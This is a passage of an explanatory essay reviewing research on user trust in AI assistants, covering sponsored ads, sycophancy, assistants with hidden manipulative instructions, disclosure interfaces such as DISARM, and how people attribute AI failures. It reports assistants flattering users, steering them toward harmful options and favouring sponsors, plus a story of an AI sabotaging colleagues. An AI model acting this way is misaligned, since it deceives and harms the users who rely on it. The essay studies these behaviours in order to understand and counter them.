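A smaller experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), measured trust in a chatbot that included ads in its answers. Participants found answers with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labeled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, although 49% still noticed no ads. A label can reduce the trust people report, but the e-book experiment gives little reason to expect that it would also change their choices.

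### Flattery

A company can also profit from flattery that makes users return. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic models in imagined and live conversations. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, reported more trust in the sycophantic model, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The flattery also reduced their willingness to act for the benefit of others.

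The experiment measured whether people intended to use a model again, so it doesn't show how many would return. But it suggests that users' ratings are a poor way to detect sycophancy, so a company that relied on them might conclude that its most sycophantic model was its best.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether a warning helps users of a sycophantic AI system. In eight-turn conversations, 2,610 participants discussed a real interpersonal dilemma with the system. They saw either no label or a permanent banner above the chat. The banner identified the system as AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or gave that warning and described the effects of sycophancy.

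The AI label made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in the system's performance by 0.11, which are small effects. People who saw the warning also said they were slightly less likely to return. But they felt just as well understood as people who saw no warning, and the system had just as much influence on them.

### Assistants with secret instructions

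In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some assistants a hidden aim that was plainly bad for the user. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant tried to help, another had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

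| | Helpful assistant | Assistant with a hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards a harmful option: money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved towards a harmful option: emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful: money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful: emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money, including 35.8% for the helpful assistant, but shows the same pattern. Most people called the manipulative assistants helpful, even though these assistants had moved many of them towards a worse choice.

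In the financial decisions, 13% of participants with the plain manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose assistant used tactics and none of those with the helpful assistant. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts than mentioned them. The tactics apparently made people more suspicious of the assistant without making it more effective, though each of these groups had only about 40 people.

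*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) extended this research to everyday questions, with 1,035 participants and assistants whose hidden aims were harmful or prosocial. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs instead of choices in an imaginary situation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report that the harmful aims produced the largest changes. They then tried to protect users from a similar assistant.

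The DISARM interface labels replies that use a manipulative tactic. Users can open a reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. After the assistant's third reply, a notice also warns users that the assistant could be manipulative. In an experiment with 488 Americans, people without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the assistant was promoting. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

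The interface also lowered users' stated trust in the assistant's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but lowered their ratings of its capability and their plans to follow its advice by only 0.52. Users evidently distinguished somewhat between motive and ability, although knowing about a bad motive also made the assistant seem less capable. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, people in both groups had less trust in AI assistants generally, which seems too broad a reaction to one assistant with secret instructions.

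Even with DISARM, people challenged the assistant's intentions in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed its claims in 28.4% and showed no resistance in about 40%. Disputing claims may be the better strategy, because users can check some of them elsewhere, whereas a manipulative assistant can deny having a motive.

The experiment probably shows DISARM at its best. The interface could read the assistant's plan for each reply, so it didn't have to detect manipulation. The assistant also had instructions to back off when users resisted. If DISARM encouraged resistance, gentler persuasion may partly explain why users' beliefs changed less.

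### Why some disclosures work better

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two disclosures for the same chatbot. The 1,500 British participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw an "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose.

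Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI, so the label gave them little new information. This is a problem for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

Learning the chatbot's instructions also lowered people's opinion of the organisation behind it. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, whereas the AI label had no such effect. Those who learned the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100 but were not significantly angrier.

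Halving the chatbot's influence doesn't necessarily make people's trust more accurate, because some of its arguments may have been good. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had told it to persuade with facts and evidence. A disclosure that makes people resist good and bad arguments equally would have the same fault as a general warning about errors. The result from DISARM is easier to interpret because the assistant there had a harmful aim.

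These disclosures may have worked better than a "Sponsored" label because they gave people more help to decide what to discount. DISARM pointed to particular phrases, and the British participants learned which conclusion the chatbot was steering them toward. Cain similarly expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount, such as professional investors. But the tasks were also very different. Someone who likes the sound of a sponsored book may read the label, understand it and sensibly choose the book anyway.

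### Does experience correct misplaced trust?

Experience may correct misplaced trust in an assistant's ability better than misplaced trust in its motives. A user who follows bad directions ends up on the wrong street and can see that the assistant made a mistake. If she follows a biased recommendation, she may get a perfectly good book and never find out what an unbiased assistant would have suggested. She would learn little even from a long run of sponsored recommendations unless she knew who the sponsors were. Flattery is even harder to learn from because it makes the answer seem better.

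Cain's experiments also suggest that experience may not be enough. In the later rounds of both, estimators learned the true value of each jar or the sale price of the previous house, but their guesses didn't improve significantly. This is weak evidence, because there were only a few of these rounds and the feedback came after participants had practised the task. Cain adds that advisers may learn more from feedback than clients, because they give advice more often than each client receives it. This could be a serious problem with AI, since a company can study millions of conversations while each user sees only her own.

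There is evidence against this argument. Some people noticed the manipulative assistants within a single conversation. Deck and Tracy's conclusion about competition suggests that clients can sometimes discipline advisers by going elsewhere. Experience also corrects trust in a system's ability less well than the argument assumes, since people struggle to recognise a language model's factual errors, and many say hallucinations haven't changed their trust.

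None of these experiments followed users for months or directly compared how quickly they learn about an assistant's ability and its motive. The argument is most convincing when the motive is hidden and the advice is good enough to use. If an assistant's bias causes losses as obvious as those from incompetence, users may stop relying on it as quickly as they would on an incompetent one, even if they never work out the cause.

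### What outside audits can add

Auditors can change only the sponsor and compare many answers. The researchers who tested drug ads used this method to find a bias that individual patients would probably have missed, because the recommendations still looked medically reasonable.

Earlier research had found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative if their instructions gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found similar behaviour in a new test of 12 models, then tested short requests that a user could add to counter it, such as asking for a table. The most effective request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But the test didn't involve real users, who might not think to ask.

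Neither audit shows that a company changed its product as a result. They also tested models under conditions researchers set up, so they can't establish how often commercial assistants favour sponsors in practice. To find that out, auditors would need to know which instructions and ads a company's assistant receives.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit too, because a company can misdescribe the instructions it gives its assistant. Reading conversations isn't yet a good substitute for access to those instructions. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulative tactics from the text of 100 replies, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. An auditor with access can compare the assistant's recommendations with and without a sponsor, and so doesn't have to decide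 whether a given sentence is manipulative.

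## Whether users blame an AI system's character or its circumstances

Many psychologists think people blame an adviser too much for a bad recommendation, even when they know that a deadline or an order lay behind it. *Correspondence bias* is the tendency to explain behavior by character even when the situation constrained it. Harman cited it when he argued against belief in character traits.

### Essays written to order

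If a situation was enough to produce someone's behaviour, an observer shouldn't also conclude that the person was disposed to behave that way. People supposedly break this rule. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare the mistake to concluding that a balloon contains helium because it rose on a windy day.

In the classic test, which Edward Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Some learned that the author had chosen the side, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Even when the side was assigned, readers thought that the author partly believed the essay, though they drew a much weaker conclusion than when the author had chosen. Jones and Harris had expected readers to infer nothing about the author's opinion from an assigned essay. Many later experiments had similar results. For example, observers may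 judge basketball players who have to shoot in a badly lit gym as less capable, even when chance decided who played there.

Gilbert and Malone argue that several mistakes can produce this result. An observer may not know about the pressure, may underestimate how strongly it affects people, may see the behaviour as more extreme than it was, or may form a first impression and fail to correct it. Users of AI systems are especially likely to be unaware of the pressure because they seldom see an assistant's instructions.

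### When blaming character is reasonable

Inferring a writer's views from an essay may be reasonable even when the position was assigned. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, point out that the usual standard assumes the assignment fully determines what people write. But some people refuse, and they are more likely to disagree with the position.

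Suppose half the students in a class support a new policy, and their instructor tells the whole class to write in favour of it. Every supporter does so, but some opponents refuse. The table shows what a reader should conclude from a favourable essay.

| Opponents who comply | All students who comply | Probability that the author is a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% | 50/85 ≈ 59% |
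| 34% | 67% | 50/67 ≈ 75% |

The last two rows match real figures. When the psychologist Steven Sherman asked students to write in favour of a controversial school policy, about 67% complied. When Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro experiment, readers assumed on average that 85% of authors would comply. If the two tasks are comparable, these readers overestimated the pressure, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts.

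Walker and colleagues also apply their model to a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar. They assume that half of visitors would donate if nobody was watching. A donation should then raise our estimate of the visitor's generosity by 0.39 standard deviations. The increase should be only 0.08 if a staff member has just pleaded with the visitor to save the museum, and 0.75 if the jar is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway.

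By the usual standard, readers who already knew an author's opinion overestimated the pressure on the author. The model can explain this result, which doesn't fit the idea that people always neglect situations. Whether readers are judging the opinion or the pressure, they treat the essay as some evidence of the cause they don't know about.

Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for their model instead of estimating them from data, so they show that an unbiased reader could give these answers, but not that real readers reason this way. Morris and Larrick provide more direct evidence, because they asked readers for their own probabilities and found that the readers' conclusions were consistent with those probabilities. In the model, an unbiased reader ignores an assigned essay almost completely once compliance exceeds about 98%. A robot reciting a script complies every time, so the defence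 does not cover readers who infer the robot's views from the script.

### A robot that has to give a speech

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) adapted the essay test for a robot. The 231 American participants watched a one-minute video of either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot, arguing for or against legal medical marijuana. They learned that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. All the participants supported legalisation, because the researchers had excluded the few who didn't.

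Participants rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it). They also gave their general impression of the speaker, from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive).

| Speaker | Belief after speech for | Belief after speech against | Impression after speech for | Impression after speech against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who chose | 5.72 | 3.81 | 6.10 | 4.93 |
| Human with an assignment | 5.31 | 4.00 | 5.74 | 5.19 |
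| Robot that chose | 5.91 | 2.62 | 5.78 | 3.91 |
| Robot with an assignment | 5.63 | 2.48 | 5.29 | 4.71 |

Participants thought that both the robot and the human believed what they said, even when the position had been assigned to them. Belief ratings for the two speeches differed by an average of 3.2 points for the robot, twice the 1.6-point difference for the human. Participants were also more confident that they knew what the robot believed than what the human believed.

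Their impressions followed a different pattern. A robot that had to give the unpopular speech made a better impression, by 0.8 points, than one that chose to. For the human speaker, the difference was less than 0.3 points and could easily be chance. Edwards and Edwards conclude that people were more generous to a robot when its unpopular behaviour was coerced, but not to a human, but they don't report directly testing whether the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the published figures puts that difference at 0.54 points, with a standard error of about 0.55, so it could also be chance.

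It seems odd to think that a robot believes a speech it had to give, yet not think less of the robot for it. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may not imagine a robot having private opinions that differ from what it says. If its program determines both its opinions and what it says, then its circumstances and its character are the same thing. Participants may have understood the robot's situation well and still given ratings that look like correspondence bias.

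Part of the difference may instead come from what participants knew beforehand. About 91% of Americans support legal medical marijuana, so it is reasonable to doubt that a particular American opposes it, even after hearing him say so, whereas nobody has a similar statistic for robots. But this explanation also predicts that people would be less sure of a robot's support than of a person's after a speech taking the popular side, and they weren't.

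### A robot with a harsh script

In Horstmann and Krämer's *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the participants were themselves the targets of the robot's behaviour. The 394 participants watched a short film about soil and then took a quiz from the robot Pepper, which they believed was talking to them live. The questions were deliberately hard, such as how big grains of sand are. After every two answers, Pepper either praised them or said things like "I am impressed by how bad you are at this."

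Some participants read that the robot Pepper decided freely what to say, and others read that a programmer had fixed its feedback in advance. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated Pepper's responsibility for the feedback at 1.97 on average, compared with 1.48 in the second group. The first group also thought Pepper was slightly more competent than the second group did.

Knowing about the program didn't make people judge a harsh robot more kindly. Ratings of its sociability, based on adjectives such as "cold" and "warm", averaged 2.27 after criticism and 3.88 after praise, and knowing about the program made no significant difference to this gap. Horstmann and Krämer take this as a sign that people underestimated the influence of the robot's circumstances.

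That conclusion may be too strong, because a robot that insults people is cold and unpleasant to talk to even if a programmer scripted the insults. The responsibility ratings are a better test of whether people considered the program, and they indicate that people did.

The results from this experiment and from the speeches seem to conflict on whether coercion improves people's impression of a robot. This may be because people find it easier to be generous to a robot that makes a speech to nobody in particular than to one that has just criticised them. The questions also differed, since the impressions in the first experiment included competence and trustworthiness.

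Both experiments used a scripted humanoid robot, and neither tested a chatbot or an AI agent under pressure. A language model can sometimes refuse an order, so obeying one may reveal more about it than a recited speech reveals about Pepper. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, all eight models refused explicit requests to break an investment limit, so a model that obeyed such a request would stand out. To repeat the essay test with AI agents, researchers could show people an agent that cheats either under a tight deadline or without one, then ask how likely it is to cheat on its next task if it has plenty of time. They could compare the answers with how often the agent actually cheats when it has plenty of time.

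### Blaming the system or the people behind it

A machine's circumstances include the people who built it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* reports that Furlough and colleagues found that people tended to blame humans first for an error, then robots, and then the environment. People blamed a robot more if the researchers described it as autonomous, but still less than they blamed the humans.

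People still hold machines responsible, however. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged the same action about equally wrong whether the pilot was a robot or a human. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes one in which 248 people consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. In another, 513 people blamed an AI system less than a person or a company for a harmful decision. They may have been looking for a human to hold responsible, which would ease Ryan's worry that blaming AI systems lets their developers escape responsibility.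 But a user who blames only the developer still needs to know whether the system will fail again.

### From one AI system to others

Blaming a failure on an AI system's character can also affect how people see other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. Participants learned that an algorithm or a person had failed at government work, such as allocating disability benefits, and judged whether another algorithm or person would fail too. They generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the person's.

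Longoni and colleagues argue that people see AI systems as more alike than they see humans, much as they tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as alike. They think this is often a mistake in government, where agencies build their own systems or buy them from different companies, so a bad system in one office is weak evidence about a system in another. A bad system could still put people off applying for benefits they need.

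Manoli and colleagues studied deliberate harm instead of errors. In their story, an office assistant, either a human or an AI, downloads malicious software so that it can blame the damage for its unfinished work. Its colleagues then can't do their jobs properly and get into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant downloads ordinary software. Participants rated how likely the group the assistant belonged to was to behave immorally, from 1 to 7.

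| Group | After the neutral story | After the harmful story | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The first two rows come from an experiment with 720 people, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The last two rows come from a second experiment, with 684 people, in which the assistant was named Ezal. One malicious AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but one malicious human had almost no effect on their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

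The name is slightly misleading, because even after reading about the malicious AI, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. It may also be reasonable that opinions about AIs changed more, since we should expect this for an unfamiliar group. If someone has dealt with 1,000 people, 100 of whom behaved badly, and with ten AI systems, one of which did, then one more bad person raises the share of bad people from 10% to 10.1%, while one more bad AI raises the share of bad AIs from 10% to 18%.

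People generalise too far when they judge other AI systems by a failure whose cause those systems don't share.

| Cause of the failure | Other AI systems that deserve less trust |
|---|---|
| Incapacity | Those with the same model or the same gap in their training data |
| Incentive | Those from the same developer, or from others paid in the same way |
| Situational pressure | Those that work under the same pressure, if most systems give way to it |
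| Disposition | Those with the same model or a similar method of training |

None of these causes justifies distrusting every AI system equally. But general wariness makes more sense for chatbots than for separately built government systems, because many companies' products can run on the same model. A user who doesn't know which model each product uses can't easily limit her distrust to the right products, so she might reasonably be cautious with several until she finds out.

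People don't always generalise from a bad experience. Horstmann and Krämer also measured how quickly 335 of their participants sorted positive and negative words after seeing pictures of robots, which is an indirect test of attitudes. Participants whom Pepper had insulted reacted no more negatively to the pictures than those it had praised. This suggests that one unpleasant machine needn't change people's feelings about machines in general, although sorting words quickly is a very different task from predicting another system's failure.

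These experiments also don't show whether people generalise further from malice than from incompetence, because Longoni and colleagues studied errors and bias, Manoli and colleagues studied deliberate harm, and the two groups asked different questions. Researchers could describe the same damage to every participant and vary only whether the system was incapable, was paid to cause it, was under pressure or was malicious. They could then ask participants about other systems that shared the model, the developer or neither.

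### From one task to others

A failure at one task can also make people expect failures at others. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a summary of laboratory experiments in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They therefore concluded too much from an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy and from its successes at tasks that humans find hard.

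People who fail at an easy task will usually fail at harder ones too. An accountant who can't count the mugs on a table, for example, probably can't do a tax return. But a language model can fail to count mugs in a picture and still be good at tax. Suppose 80% of models are good at tax, and good and bad ones are equally likely to miscount mugs. After watching a model miscount, a user should still think there is an 80% chance that it is good at tax. If she stops using it for tax because of the mugs, she is distrusting it more widely than its failure to count justifies.

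The same assumption can make people trust a model on too many other tasks after it solves a hard mathematics problem. In both cases, the user treats a specific ability as a sign of general intelligence. This is a mistake about competence, but it resembles correspondence bias.

The research also included a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from less human-like answers, even though these were no less informative than other answers. An odd answer may therefore reduce trust in an assistant more than a conventional answer that is equally unhelpful.

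### Reasons for distrust on Reddit

In experiments, researchers decide which causes people hear about. To see which causes people raise themselves, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, 2025) analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Human annotators labelled a sample of the posts, and language models labelled the full set. The models labelled 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust, 1% as expressing both and the rest as expressing neither.

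A post could express several reasons for distrust. The table gives the models' counts as a share of the roughly 63,600 posts that expressed any distrust. The last column covers the much smaller human-labelled sample and gives the number of posts for which most labellers chose that reason.

| Reason for distrust | Posts, according to the models | Share of posts expressing distrust | Posts in the human sample |
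|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 56,257 | 88% | 689 |
| Incompetence | 42,312 | 66% | 563 |
| Unfamiliarity | 24,469 | 38% | 23 |
| Opaqueness | 24,407 | 38% | 114 |
| Deception | 23,478 | 37% | 159 |
| Dishonesty | 17,631 | 28% | 156 |
| Malevolence | 10,303 | 16% | 60 |

Complaints about performance were much more common than complaints about motives. Unreliability was about 11 times as common as malevolence in the human labels and about 5 times as common in the models' labels. The models' labels probably overcount the rarer reasons, since they matched the human labels poorly for several of them. Unfamiliarity was by far the rarest reason in the human labels but the third most common in the models' labels.

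The deception category includes hallucination, so it combines users who think a chatbot lied to them with users who noticed a mistake, and it can't show how many suspected a motive. No category covers situational pressure or a developer's incentives, although posts expressing distrust mentioned the companies responsible more often than posts expressing trust did.

People may complain more about performance because they see more of it. Most posts cited personal experience, which often doesn't reveal a hidden motive. The low number of complaints about malevolence therefore doesn't mean that people would forgive it, or that AI systems rarely have bad dispositions. Reddit users who discuss AI also aren't typical of the public.

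The posts stop in June 2025, so they can't show how people reacted to the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Those incidents could have made suspicion of AI agents' intentions more common, but a survey question about trust in general wouldn't reveal that. Researchers would have to ask separately whether people blamed the agent's abilities, its disposition, the company's test setup, or the company's reasons for running the test. They could also give half the respondents the company's explanation that the agent thought it was in a simulation, to see whether this changes whom they blame.
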